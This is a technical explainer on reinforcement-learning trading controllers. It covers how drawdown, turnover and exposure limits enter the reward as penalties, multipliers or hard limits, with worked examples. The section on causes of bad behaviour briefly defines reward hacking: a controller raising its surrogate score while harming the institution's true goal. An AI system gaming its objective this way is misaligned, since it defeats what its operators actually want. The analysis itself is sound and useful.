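# Surrogate objectives for trading controllers under risk limits

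## What a trading controller is trained to do, and what the institution wants

A trading controller is a program that decides what to trade based on market data and an account's current holdings. People can write one by hand as a set of fixed rules. A learned controller is instead trained through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a computer runs the controller through many rounds of past or simulated trading, scores its decisions with a formula, and adjusts it to raise the total score.

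The formula is a surrogate objective that stands in for the true goal, which is what the institution would judge the controller by if it could state and measure everything it cares about. A bank or fund wants to make a profit lawfully, within limits on losses, trading volume and exposure, and with enough capital left after a crash to keep operating. Formulas in the research literature include profit and some of the limits, but mostly leave out the rest.

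### One step of trading, and what training does with it

In *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance*, Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay (2024) survey 167 publications and explain how the terms of reinforcement learning apply to finance. The agent is the trader or portfolio manager. The state is the information the agent has about the market and its own account, the action is a trade or a set of target positions, and the reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Training changes the policy, which is the rule that turns states into actions.

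If a trading simulator blurs the order of events within a step, later prices can leak into the controller's decision, and the controller earns profits that no real account could have earned. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes a simulator for currency trading on hourly prices that fixes this order. The controller observes the closing price of one hour and chooses an action. The simulator fills the order at the opening price of the next hour, made worse by the bid-ask spread and by slippage (the gap between the quoted price and the price an order gets), and deducts commission. It then revalues the position at that hour's close and uses the change in the account to calculate the reward.

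*GIFT* offers a compact example of a reward. In *GIFT* (2026) the controller chooses portfolio weights each day, meaning the share of the account in each asset, and receives

reward = portfolio return − c × (sum of absolute changes in weights),

where c is the cost per unit traded. *The Enhanced Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses the logarithm of the account's growth after costs. Its objective is the expected sum of these logarithms, with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, the logarithms add up to the logarithm of final wealth over initial wealth.

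Training must identify which actions lead to a high total reward, even though a purchase today may pay off only weeks later. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (Felizardo, Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes one standard method, Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate of the total future reward from each action in each state. After every step, it adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning needs a short list of actions, such as buy, hold and sell, but proximal policy optimisation (PPO) can also handle continuous positions. In PPO, the policy varies its actions at random, and a second network, the critic, estimates the total reward to expect from each state. Training then makes actions slightly more probable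 if they lead to more reward than the critic estimated.

Neither procedure includes a mandate, so a limit affects the policy only if someone writes it into the reward, the training procedure or the set of available actions.

### The risk measures on a small account

Suppose a controller starts with $100,000 in cash and can trade two assets, A and B. The interest rate is zero, and trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded. The controller puts the whole account into A and sells B short for half the account's value, which means it borrows B, sells it, and gains if B's price falls. After two days it cuts both positions.

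| Day | Weights of A, B | Returns of A, B | Gross, net exposure | Turnover | Return after cost | Account at close | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, −50% | +2%, −2% | 150%, 50% | 150% | +2.85% | $102,850 | 0% |
| 2 | 100%, −50% | −3%, +2% | 150%, 50% | 0% | −4.00% | $98,736 | 4.00% |
| 3 | 60%, −20% | +1%, −2% | 80%, 40% | 70% | +0.93% | $99,654 | 3.11% |
| 4 | 60%, −20% | +4%, +2% | 80%, 40% | 0% | +2.00% | $101,647 | 1.17% |

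Drawdown is the percentage by which the account has fallen from its highest value so far. The peak here is $102,850, and on day 4 the account is still 1.17% below it, although it has made money overall.

Turnover is the sum of absolute changes in weights at a rebalancing. The table's figure of 220% over the four days measures changes from one target to the next. But A rose and B fell on day 1, so the weights drifted to 99.2% and −47.6%, and restoring the targets takes trades worth 3.2% of the account. With drift included, the four-day total is 228%, so whether the account stays within a 225% turnover limit depends on the convention. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes drift in the turnover for its training environment but not in several of its evaluations.

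Gross exposure is the sum of the absolute position weights, and net exposure is long weights minus short weights. *Chapter II General Provisions* of the UK fund rules likewise defines exposure under the gross method as the sum of the absolute values of all positions, excluding cash. Leverage is gross exposure divided by the value of the account, so it is 1.5 on the first two days and 0.8 afterwards. The *Hedge Fund Monitor* of the US Office of Financial Research (OFR) divides gross assets by net assets instead. By that definition, leverage is 1.2 on days 3 and 4, because the account's cash, including the proceeds of the short sale, counts as an asset.

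The Sharpe ratio is the mean return in excess of the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. The mean here is 0.445%, the standard deviation is 3.07% and the ratio is 0.145 per day, using the sample formula from Deng, Dulaney and McCann, which divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1. Four days are far too few to estimate the ratio. It also penalises large gains as much as large losses, as CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* points out. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead measures the average loss in only the worst given share of outcomes. For the worst quarter of these four days, that is the 4% loss on day 2.

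The four daily rewards on this account, computed as in *GIFT*, add up to 1.78%, but the account grew by only 1.65%. The figures differ because recovering from a 4% loss takes a gain of more than 4%. Using logarithmic returns removes this particular gap.

### The parts of the institution's goal

An institution has to weigh return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown together. Saidd trained one controller with ten available actions and another with three. The ten-action controller returned 57.09%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.765 and a worst drawdown of 2.31%. The three-action controller returned 33.21%, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.433 and a worst drawdown of 0.29%. Which one an institution should prefer depends on its risk limits and on whether it could run the three-action strategy at a larger size.

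**Return after real costs.** Past prices give the return before costs, but the costs need a separate model. Pippas and colleagues find that researchers often treat costs as fixed and assume that every order executes. A fuller model includes the spread, slippage, the fee for borrowing shares to sell short and the interest on borrowed cash. Saidd warns that a policy can be profitable only because the simulator is permissive.

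Some trading limits must hold however much profit an order promises. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. A fund's own mandate can similarly set ceilings on drawdown, turnover and exposure. A program can calculate all of these from prices and holdings, so a formula can include them, but a formula that adds and subtracts terms will tend to trade them off against return.

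**Capital left after rare losses.** A formula can't account for losses worse than those in its data. Saidd's training prices run from January 2022 to January 2025. His reward heavily penalizes forced liquidation, in which the broker closes the account's positions because too little capital remains, but the penalty affects learning only if liquidations happen during training. A simulator can generate crashes worse than any in the past, but someone has to decide how often they occur, and past prices provide little evidence for that choice.

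**Lawful conduct.** Some legal duties can be checked one order at a time, such as whether the firm may trade a given security. Manipulation is harder to detect because it can lie in a pattern of orders that each look harmless. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the self-regulatory body of US brokers, recommends post-trade reviews for manipulative patterns and reports that some firms failed to conduct them. The rule also protects other market participants and the stability of the financial system. Profit and loss computed from past prices does not measure legal compliance or harm to the wider market.

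**Capacity** is the amount of capital a strategy can manage before its own trades move prices enough to eliminate the return. Historical prices formed without the controller's orders, so they do not show how the market would have responded to them. Pippas and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume the investor cannot influence the market, which in effect assumes a small investor. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) penalises turnover partly because heavy trading is harder to carry out at scale. This helps, but it does not show the institution at what size the profit disappears.

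### Where a limit can enter

Designers can impose a risk limit in three ways. A penalty reduces the reward as the limited quantity grows, so the controller can still exceed the limit when the extra return outweighs the penalty. A constraint with a multiplier also reduces the reward, but training raises the multiplier while the controller exceeds the limit and lowers it while the controller stays below it. A hard limit restricts the controller's actions so that it cannot take a forbidden position.

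One system can combine these forms. Saidd's simulator caps leverage at 30 times and replaces an illegal action with "hold", and his reward penalises heavy use of margin well before the cap. A system's label does not reliably show which form it uses. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) trains a controller with a penalty on squared drawdown. It warns readers that this is not Lagrangian constrained optimisation (the technical name for the multiplier form), because its released files carry an older label.

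*SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) shows that, in its model, a quadratic turnover penalty is mathematically indistinguishable from a higher trading cost. But the cost is an estimate of slippage in the market, while the penalty reflects what the mandate allows. If slippage falls, the institution should lower the cost estimate and leave the penalty unchanged, which it can do only if it kept the two numbers separate.

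### Three causes of bad behaviour

When a controller behaves badly, the training objective may be wrong, the training market may be wrong, or the optimiser may have failed to find the best policy for a correct objective. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a stronger optimiser can make a wrong objective more harmful.

If the formula for the surrogate objective is wrong, the policy that scores highest is not the one the institution would choose. Reward hacking occurs when the controller raises the surrogate objective in a way that lowers performance on the true goal. Any added penalty carries some risk of this. Saidd cites a known result that only a special class of added terms is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and penalties on drawdown, overtrading or margin use generally fall outside it. These penalties are meant to change the best policy, but they may change it more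 than the designer intended.

The other two causes are easiest to see in a trading problem that has already been solved. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) uses a game in which a broker takes orders from clients, one of whom has private information, and hedges the resulting inventory in the market. The broker has to balance the expense of trading fast against the exposure from trading slowly. Earlier mathematical work gives the best trading speed in every state.

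One experiment halved the execution cost but kept a policy calculated for the original cost. That policy earned 0.296, against 0.530 for a policy recalculated at the new cost. The form of the payoff was still right, but the policy was calculated for a cost that no longer applied. Further training with PPO closed only 2.22% of the gap.

In another experiment, PPO performed badly even though the market and the reward formula were both correct. Wong and Campajola derived a reward whose expected total equals the broker's true expected payoff, up to a fixed constant, and trained PPO on it for four million steps with each of five random seeds. The known solution earned 0.13 on average, while the better of their two PPO designs earned −7.06. Errors from dividing time into steps were far too small to explain the gap. The network was probably large enough, since the same architecture closely imitated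 the known solution when trained to copy it, though they ran that check only in a simpler version of the game without random client orders. The critic seems a more likely cause. Its rankings of 120 pairs of nearby actions matched simulated returns 51.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Multiplying every reward by 100, which doesn't change which policy is best, cut the payoff by a further 29 on average.

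The diagnosis is rarely as clear with real price data, because nobody knows the best policy. When Saidd added reward components in stages, the Sharpe ratio went from 0.412 to 0.237, then to 0.687, 0.410 and finally 0.765. The dips may mean that some penalties pushed the policy in the wrong direction, but they may equally be due to chance, since he ran each version with a single random seed.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

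For an assumed price process, a mathematical proof can show which policy maximises a given formula, and therefore whether a penalty reproduces a risk limit or distorts it. The proof does not establish whether real prices follow that process or whether a training algorithm would find the policy.

Controlled simulation can test the algorithm because the experimenter knows the market, can change one thing at a time and can repeat the run with new random seeds. The size of an effect may not carry over to real trading, but if a method fails in a simple market with a correct reward, there is little reason to trust it in a harder one.

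A backtest runs a strategy on historical prices as if it had traded at the time. The prices include real crashes and regime changes, but they cover only one history and normally do not respond to the controller's orders. Researchers who try many strategies on the same history can also end up reporting the luckiest one. A result on the training data is even weaker evidence. Saidd set aside the last 5,000 hours of each currency pair and never used them, so his 57.09% return was measured on the same prices the controller learned from, and he makes no claim about other prices.

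Records of live trading show actual fills, costs and breaches of limits, and they are the only direct evidence on capacity and lawful conduct. However, it is hard to attribute a loss or a fine to the training formula, because the records seldom include the formula and never show what the same firm would have done under a different one. FINRA's findings, for example, list missing order limits and unreasonable credit thresholds. They are good evidence about brokers' controls but provide no evidence about how the algorithms behind the orders were trained.

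## Drawdown limits: the optimal policy and the penalties that stand in for it

A drawdown limit depends on the account's highest past value, so an account worth $90,000 may be at its peak or close to breaching the limit. In the 1990s mathematicians worked out the best way to trade under such a limit, and their solution is a standard for judging the penalties that designers use in training.

### The best policy above a moving floor

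Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, considered an investor who never wants to lose more than a fixed percentage of the highest wealth reached so far. If M is that peak and α is a number between 0 and 1, wealth W must stay above the floor αM. They assumed constant relative risk aversion, which means that the investor's attitude to losing a given percentage of wealth is the same at every level of wealth. The best policy is then to hold

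risky position = m × (W − αM).

The distance W − αM is often called the cushion. For an investor who wants the highest long-run growth rate, *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) gives the multiple m as the Kelly fraction, the share of wealth the investor would put into the risky asset if there were no floor. In the standard model with one risky asset, that share is the expected excess return divided by the variance. For an asset with an expected excess return of 12% a year and a volatility of 20%, m is 0.12 / 0.04 = 3.

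With a multiple of 3 and a floor at 80% of the peak, the policy holds these positions:

| Peak | Floor | Wealth | Cushion | Risky position | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 60% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 100 | 80 | 82 | 2 | 6 | 7% |
| 110 | 88 | 110 | 22 | 66 | 60% |

Without the 20% drawdown limit, the investor would hold 300% of wealth in the asset. The limit cuts that position by four fifths when the account is at its peak. Under this policy, the investor sells as the account falls and buys back as it recovers.

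A gain adds more to the cushion when wealth is below its peak than when it is at the peak. With the peak at 100 and the floor at 80, a rise in wealth from 90 to 100 doubles the cushion because the floor doesn't move. A further rise to 110 lifts the floor by 8, so the cushion grows by only 2. Grossman and Zhou show that the risky position can be expected to rise when wealth is near the floor. They also conjecture that investors' reluctance to add risk at the peak would create resistance as prices approach an all-time high.

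Cvitanić and Karatzas (1994) extended the solution to several risky assets and linked it to an ordinary investment problem with no drawdown limit. Cherny and Obłój (2011), in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model*, prove a similar link for a much wider class of markets. An investor with risk aversion ρ and a floor at αM achieves the same long-run value as an investor with risk aversion α + ρ(1 − α) and no floor. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the second investor's risk aversion is 0.9. But the two investors follow different strategies, and the second can suffer arbitrarily large drawdowns. A controller can therefore match the long-run value of a policy that respects the drawdown limit and still break that limit.

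Some systems aim to control drawdown through general caution alone. *CAST* (Peng, Khushi and Poon, 2026) describes a stock-trading system in which one program forecasts prices and another picks the trades that maximize forecast profit minus a penalty on trade size multiplied by forecast uncertainty. The paper reports substantially lower maximum drawdowns than competing methods over a 15-year test window in four stock markets. But neither the formula nor the program's record of the account includes the account's peak, so with the same forecasts, holdings and cash, the system makes the same trades at the peak as it does 30% below it.

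### How a price gap breaks the guarantee

Grossman and Zhou's model assumes that prices move without jumps and that the investor can rebalance continuously at no cost. Under these assumptions, the position shrinks fast enough as wealth falls that wealth never reaches 80.

A real controller trades at intervals, and prices can gap in between. With a multiple of 3, the loss exceeds the cushion if the asset falls by more than one third between two trades. If the account stands at its peak of 100 with 60 in the asset, a 40% gap loses 24 and leaves 76, a drawdown of 24%. If the account has fallen to 82 with 6 in the asset, the same gap leaves 79.6. The breach is larger from the peak because the position is larger. A multiple of 10 would reduce the tolerable gap to 10%.

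Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, derives the exact condition for trading at intervals. A position keeps the account within a limit d after every possible return if and only if

worst loss on the position over the next period + costs ≤ W − (1 − d)M.

The right-hand side is again the cushion. The condition requires no probabilities, but it does require a set containing every return that can occur. The paper's numerical example uses the 2,910 daily returns of a US stock fund and a long-term Treasury bond fund between January 2015 and July 2026. The guarantee can fail on a day that is worse for the chosen position than any day in that sample.

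Trading at intervals also changes which policy is best. Klass and Nowicki showed in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) that the original rule no longer maximises long-run growth in discrete time. Hsieh instead computes a policy for a fixed number of periods by working backwards from the last one. For each ratio of wealth to peak, the calculation finds the safe position with the highest expected final wealth. It assumes that returns are independent across periods.

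Adjusting to the drawdown can allow a much larger starting position. Suppose that the risky asset can lose at most 12% in a day, trading is free, and the account must stay within a 20% drawdown for 252 trading days. A policy that always holds the same share of wealth in the asset must stay within the limit even if the worst loss occurs every day. By Hsieh's formula, it can lose at most 1 − 0.8^(1/252), or 0.089%, a day, so it can hold only 0.74% of wealth in the asset. A policy that shrinks its position after each loss can safely start with 167% of wealth. Hsieh proves that the best policy of this kind never has a lower expected return than a fixed-share policy under the same limit.

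### Why the controller must observe its peak

Two accounts are each worth 90, with floors at 80% of their peaks. The first is at its peak, so its floor is 72 and its cushion is 18. Under the rule with a multiple of 3, it holds 54. The second peaked at 110, so its floor is 88, its cushion is 2 and it holds only 6.

A controller that observes market data, cash and holdings, but not the peak, cannot tell these accounts apart. Training pushes it towards a compromise that depends on how often each case occurs in the data. A position of 30 would be needlessly small for the first account, while a 6.7% fall in the asset would take the second to its floor. The critic, which estimates future reward, also sees identical observations lead to different penalties, and the difference looks like noise. Longer training does not help because the peak is missing from the input. A network with memory could reconstruct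 the peak from past account values, but only if it had observed the account when the peak occurred.

In Hsieh's 2026 model, the best position, as a share of wealth, depends only on the time remaining and the ratio of current wealth to peak wealth, so a designer could fix the problem by giving the controller that ratio as one extra input.

The controller in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, which section 1 mentioned for its squared drawdown penalty, has 421 inputs: cash and, for each of 30 stocks, the price, the holding, eight technical indicators and four scores a language model gave to the news. The network could calculate the account's current value from these inputs, but not its peak, which the reward depends on at every step.

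### Four penalties on two paths

Designers who train a controller usually replace the floor with a penalty. The main options are to penalize drawdown at every step, its square, only increases in drawdown, or the maximum drawdown over the episode (one run of training from start to finish). These penalties can rank the same two outcomes differently.

Suppose the mandate sets a 15% drawdown limit. On path A, the account goes 100, 110, 88, 110, 110, 110 and breaches the limit with a 20% drawdown that lasts one day. On path B, it goes 100, 110, 99, 99, 99, 110 and stays within the limit, with a 10% drawdown that lasts three days. Both paths end at 110, so their scores differ only by the penalty.

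| Penalty, in percentage points | Path A | Path B | Higher-scoring path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of drawdown levels | 20 | 30 | A, which breaches the limit |
| Sum of squared levels | 400 | 300 | B |
| Sum of increases | 20 | 10 | B |
| Maximum over the episode | 20 | 10 | B |

The level penalty scores the breaching path higher because three mild days add up to a larger penalty than one severe day. Squaring the drawdown fixes this example, but if path B spent five days at 10% instead of three, its squared penalty would be 500 and path A would again score higher. A level penalty also depends on the time step. For the same drawdown and profit, a controller that trades hourly receives a penalty many times larger than one that trades daily, so the designer has to adjust the penalty's weight.

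The increase penalty ignores how long a drawdown lasts, but it grows with every new fall. Three separate drops of 10%, each followed by a full recovery, never breach the limit but receive a penalty of 30, while path A receives only 20. The designer can't fix this by subtracting from the penalty when the account recovers. The additions and subtractions would then sum to the drawdown on the last day, which is zero on both paths, so the penalty would not affect the ranking.

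Only a penalty on the maximum drawdown always ranks paths by the quantity in the mandate. It is harder to learn from, because the controller receives a single number at the end and training must determine which of many trades caused it. The program could instead penalize each new worst drawdown as it happens. But after one 20% drawdown, later drawdowns of up to 20% would add no penalty for the rest of the episode, and the controller would need to observe its worst drawdown so far as well as its peak.

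None of these penalties includes the 15% limit. A designer could penalize only drawdown above 15%, which gives a penalty of 5 on path A and 0 on path B. But the controller would get no signal from this penalty until an account breached the limit in training.

### Two measures that make optimisation easier

Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin proposed conditional drawdown at risk (CDaR), which applies CVaR to drawdowns, in *Portfolio optimization with drawdown constraints* (2004). For a parameter β, CDaR is the mean of the worst (1 − β) share of drawdowns along the path. It equals the average drawdown when β is 0 and approaches the maximum drawdown as β approaches 1.

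The choice of β can reverse the ranking of the two paths above, which have six observations each. The worst half of the drawdowns averages 6.7% on path A and 10% on path B, so path A looks safer. The worst third averages 10% on both. The worst sixth, a single observation, is 20% on path A and 10% on path B, so path B looks safer. A 15% limit on CDaR over the worst half would therefore allow path A, even though its drawdown reached 20%.

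In return, the problem becomes much easier to solve. Chekhlov and his co-authors look for a single set of portfolio weights to hold throughout, and reduce the search to a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. This works because they add up returns without compounding them, as Hsieh (2022) points out in *On Solving Robust Log-Optimal Portfolio*. The account value is then a linear function of the weights, and the drawdown on each date is the largest of several linear functions. *Drawdown Part 1*, a set of slides on drawdown measures, explains the remaining step for CVaR, which is to replace the average over the worst cases with a convex piecewise-linear function. Leaving out compounding makes the result less accurate. For example, five daily losses of 5% add up to 25% but reduce a real account by 22.6%.

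Hsieh's 2022 paper proposes a surrogate that keeps compounding. If D is one minus the maximum drawdown and δ is the limit, the constraint is

E[log D] ≥ log(1 − δ),

where E is the average over all possible paths. D is the smallest ratio of a later account value to an earlier one, so log D is the smallest sum of logarithmic returns over any stretch of the path. With fixed weights, each logarithmic return is a concave function of the weights, and taking sums, minimums and averages preserves this property. The set of allowed weights is therefore convex, which means that any mixture of two allowed portfolios is also allowed. An optimiser that maximises expected logarithmic growth over this set cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

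The surrogate limits an average, whereas the original constraint covers every path. Every portfolio that meets the original limit therefore also meets the surrogate, but the reverse is not true. With a 15% limit, for example, a portfolio meets the surrogate if its maximum drawdown is 5% on nine paths in ten and 68% on the tenth. The logarithm does rule out any chance of losing everything, since log D would be minus infinity on such a path. Hsieh proves that the surrogate is convex and presents it as a direction for future work, but the paper's tests on stock prices do not use it.

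Both methods use fixed weights, so they lose the optimal policy's most valuable feature, which is that it shrinks positions as the cushion shrinks. Restoring that feature makes the optimisation harder. Hsieh (2023), in *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading*, uses the cushion rule with a single constant to choose, and notes that finding the best constant is generally a non-convex problem that often requires simulation. A neural-network controller can learn to shrink its positions, but training it is non-convex whichever drawdown measure the designer picks. Convexity is the main reason to accept these surrogates' inaccuracies, and that reason largely disappears in reinforcement learning.

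### When expected profit outbids the penalty

A penalty puts a price on drawdown, and a controller will pay that price if it expects enough profit. Suppose an account at its peak can make a bet that gains or loses L% with a 60% chance of winning, and each squared percentage point of drawdown costs 1/60 of a point of profit. The expected reward is

0.2L − 0.4L²/60,

which is highest at L = 15. The penalty seems to enforce a 15% limit. But if the chance of winning rises to 70%, the expected reward becomes 0.4L − 0.3L²/60 and the best bet is L = 40. The same penalty now leads the controller to risk 40% of the account, while a true 15% limit would still stop it at 15. The chance of winning also need not be real. If the training data come from an unusually strong market, the controller learns to expect profits that justify drawdowns the institution would never accept.

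A linear penalty is even less stable. With a penalty of c per point of drawdown, the expected reward from the 60% bet is (0.2 − 0.4c)L, so the controller bets nothing if c is above 0.5 and as much as its leverage limit allows if c is below 0.5. Unlike a multiplier, the weight of an ordinary penalty stays where the designer set it throughout training.

The weight also has to match the units of profit. In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces*, the reward is

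0.0001 × (change in account value / initial value) − 0.1 × (drawdown)².

With these numbers, one day at a drawdown of 10% incurs a penalty of 0.001, which equals the reward for a profit of ten times the initial account, so holding cash would be best on almost any day. If the program instead measured profit in dollars on a $1 million account, a 1% gain would earn a reward of 1 and the penalty would hardly matter.

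Despite the drawdown penalty, the trained controller's maximum drawdown between 2019 and 2023 was 42.5%, compared with 36.7% for holding all 30 stocks in equal amounts. In 2022 it lost 38.9%, while the passive portfolio lost 29.0%. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* varies the news signals and the learning algorithm but not the penalty, so its experiments cannot show whether the penalty reduced or increased the drawdown. The missing peak in the penalty, a poorly trained policy, or a mismatch between the printed formula and the program could each explain why the penalty failed to protect the account.

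### The retreat to cash, and restarting

A controller that strictly respects the floor can become unable to recover. With the account at 82, a floor of 80 and a multiple of 3, the policy holds only 6 in the risky asset. The cushion has to grow from 2 to 20 before the account is back at 100. If prices rise smoothly, the cushion grows with the cube of the price, so the asset has to gain about 115%. Choppy prices make recovery harder because the policy buys after rises and sells after falls. If the asset has a volatility of 20% and ends the year where it began, the cushion shrinks by about 11%. Hsieh's 2026 theorem shows that zero is the only safe position once the cushion is gone, so the account stays in cash.

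Penalties can cause a similar retreat or do the opposite. Suppose an account stands at 90 after a peak of 100, with 20 days left in the episode. The controller can stay in cash, or it can first make one bet with a 55% chance of gaining 10 and a 45% chance of losing 10, then stay in cash.

| Penalty over the 20 days | Stay in cash | Bet once, then hold cash |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of levels | 200 | 180 on average |
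| Sum of squared levels | 2,000 | 3,600 on average |
| Sum of increases from now on | 0 | 4.5 on average |

The squared and increase penalties favour cash, but the level penalty favours the bet because a recovery removes the penalty on every remaining day. This advantage grows with the length of the episode. With 200 days left, the bet reduces the total penalty by 200 points on average, although its expected profit is only 1 point. A penalty meant to discourage drawdowns can therefore encourage a controller to take more risk during one.

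Hsieh's 2023 paper proposes a restart mechanism to address the retreat. When the drawdown comes within a set distance of the limit, the program resets the recorded drawdown to zero and starts trading again with a smaller multiple. The paper tests the mechanism on a world stock fund with a 10% limit and on Bitcoin with a 20% limit, from January 2020 to September 2022.

| Asset and policy | Return | Maximum drawdown |
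|---|---|---|
| Stock fund, buy and hold | 10.64% | 34.24% |
| Stock fund, no restart | −8.42% | 10.00% |
| Stock fund, with restart | 20.97% | 10.00% |
| Bitcoin, buy and hold | 170.43% | 72.12% |
| Bitcoin, no restart | 17.41% | 20.00% |
| Bitcoin, with restart | 101.82% | 20.18% |

Without restarts, the stock-fund account lost most of what the limit allowed and missed the recovery after the crash of March 2020. Restarting turned that loss into a gain, but both assets ended the period higher than they began, which favours any policy that goes back into the market. In a market that keeps falling, each restart permits another loss, and three successive losses of 10% compound to a drawdown of 27.1% from the original peak. The restart formula shrinks positions over time, but slowly at first. Fifty days into the 684-day test of the stock fund, around the middle of March 2020, its time factor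 would have cut the multiple by only 7%.

The Bitcoin account also went slightly over its 20% limit, although the same policy without restarts stayed within it. The mathematical guarantee covers only the drawdown since the last restart. That may satisfy an institution that reviews a strategy after a 10% loss and then grants it a new limit, but it would not satisfy a client who measures losses from the account's all-time high.

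### When the peak starts again

Any reset of the peak changes the controller's behaviour, even if the market hasn't moved. Suppose an account has fallen from 110 to 93.5, exactly at a 15% limit. The rule with a multiple of 3 then holds none of the risky asset. If the peak resets at the start of a new year, the cushion rises to 14 and the rule buys 42 of the risky asset. The new floor is 79.5, which is 28% below the old peak.

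Training usually resets the peak unintentionally, because each episode starts with a new account. With 60-day episodes, the controller never trains on a drawdown longer than 60 days, and it always starts with a full cushion. In use, it may take over an account that has been below its peak for a year. If the mandate measures losses from the all-time high, the designer can reduce this mismatch by starting some episodes partway through a drawdown and including the old peak in the controller's input.

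## Turnover and exposure limits: how penalties and hard limits change the trades

A drawdown limit depends on the account's whole history, but a program can check turnover and exposure at each rebalancing from the old and new weights. Designers therefore have more choice in how to limit turnover and exposure. They usually penalize turnover and enforce exposure limits on the controller's output.

### A turnover penalty in one period

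Suppose a controller chooses the weight w of one risky asset for one period. Before any charge for trading, its reward is

0.06w − 0.06w²,

where the first term is the expected return and the second is a charge for risk. A little more weight changes the reward at the rate 0.06 − 0.12w. This is zero at w = 0.5, so the target is 50%.

With a proportional penalty of 0.012 per unit of change in weight, buying raises the objective only while 0.06 − 0.12w is above 0.012, which means w is below 0.4. By the same reasoning, selling raises it only while w is above 0.6. Between 40% and 60% the controller does best by not trading, and a controller that starts at 20% buys up to 40% and stops.

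A quadratic penalty of 0.06 times the squared change, by contrast, barely penalizes the first small trade but penalizes each further trade more. A controller holding 20% buys until the marginal gain, 0.06 − 0.12w, equals the marginal penalty, 0.12(w − 0.2). This gives w = 0.35, halfway to the target. With a coefficient of k instead of 0.06, the controller would cover 0.06/(0.06 + k) of the distance.

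Some designers charge a fixed amount for each asset traded, whatever the size of the trade. Moving to the target from a distance of 10 percentage points gains 0.0006, so a fixed charge of 0.0006 also produces a no-trade band from 40% to 60%. But once the controller trades, it moves the holding all the way to the 50% target.

| Starting weight | Proportional penalty | Quadratic penalty | Fixed charge |
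|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 35% | 50% |
| 45% | 45% | 47.5% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 70% | 50% |

A quadratic penalty suits a large fund whose orders move prices, because it breaks big trades into pieces. But it also leads the controller to keep placing tiny orders, which is expensive for an account with a minimum commission.

None of the three penalties caps turnover. If the expected return rises from 0.06 to 0.09 per unit of weight, the target becomes 75% and the proportional band moves to between 65% and 85%. The holder of 20% then buys 45 points instead of 20, under the same penalty. A hard limit of 25 points per rebalancing would stop the purchase at a weight of 45%.

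### Trading over many periods

The controller pays for a trade once but benefits from the better position for as long as it holds it. If the target stays at 50% for ten periods, a controller holding 20% should buy until 10 × (0.06 − 0.12w) equals 0.012, which gives a weight of 49% instead of 40%. A controller that values future rewards should therefore have a narrower band than the one-period calculation gives if the target is stable. If the target moves, the controller may have to reverse today's trade tomorrow, which is a reason to wait.

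Davis and Norman (1990), in *Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs*, solved this problem for an investor who holds cash and one risky asset, pays proportional costs and spends from the account indefinitely. As in the one-period problem, the best policy is to do nothing while the risky asset's weight is inside a no-trade region, and to trade just enough at the edge to stay inside.

As costs rise, the region widens proportionally less than the one-period band. If the region extends b on either side of the target, the average loss from being off target is proportional to b², and the trading needed to keep a randomly drifting weight inside the region is proportional to 1/b. For a small cost c, the best b minimises b² + kc/b, where k is a constant, so b grows with the cube root of c. Doubling the cost therefore widens the region by about 26%, whereas it would double the width of the one-period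 band.

*Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2013) solves the quadratic case for an investor who predicts returns from several signals, some of which fade faster than others. In each period, the investor should trade a fixed fraction of the way from the current portfolio to an "aim" portfolio. The aim averages the portfolio that would be best today without costs and those that the investor expects to be best later, so it gives more weight to signals that last.

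Adding a second period to the quadratic example shows why. The holder again starts at 20%, with a target of 50% today, and the best one-period trade raises the holding to 35%. If the target will still be 50% tomorrow, the best trade today raises it to 38%. If the signal disappears and tomorrow's target is zero, the best trade today raises it only to 28%, because the holder would soon have to pay to sell.

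To learn either policy, a controller needs its current weights as an input. In *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading*, Khubiyev, Semenov and colleagues (2026) train networks to trade 61 cryptocurrencies and add turnover penalties to the training objective. The inputs are 20 days of past returns, not current holdings, so an account with 20% of its value in a coin gets the same new weight as an account with 90%. The network can reduce its turnover by responding less to new prices, but it cannot learn a no-trade band.

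### Charging for the same trade twice

If the simulator already deducts trading costs from the account, a turnover penalty adds a second charge for the same trade. For example, if the simulator deducts 0.012 per unit traded and the designer adds a penalty of 0.012, the controller acts as if trading cost 0.024 per unit. Its one-period no-trade band widens to between 30% and 70%, so the holder of 20% buys only up to 30%. With a quadratic cost and an equal quadratic penalty, the same holder moves a third of the way to the target instead of half, and also ends at 30%.

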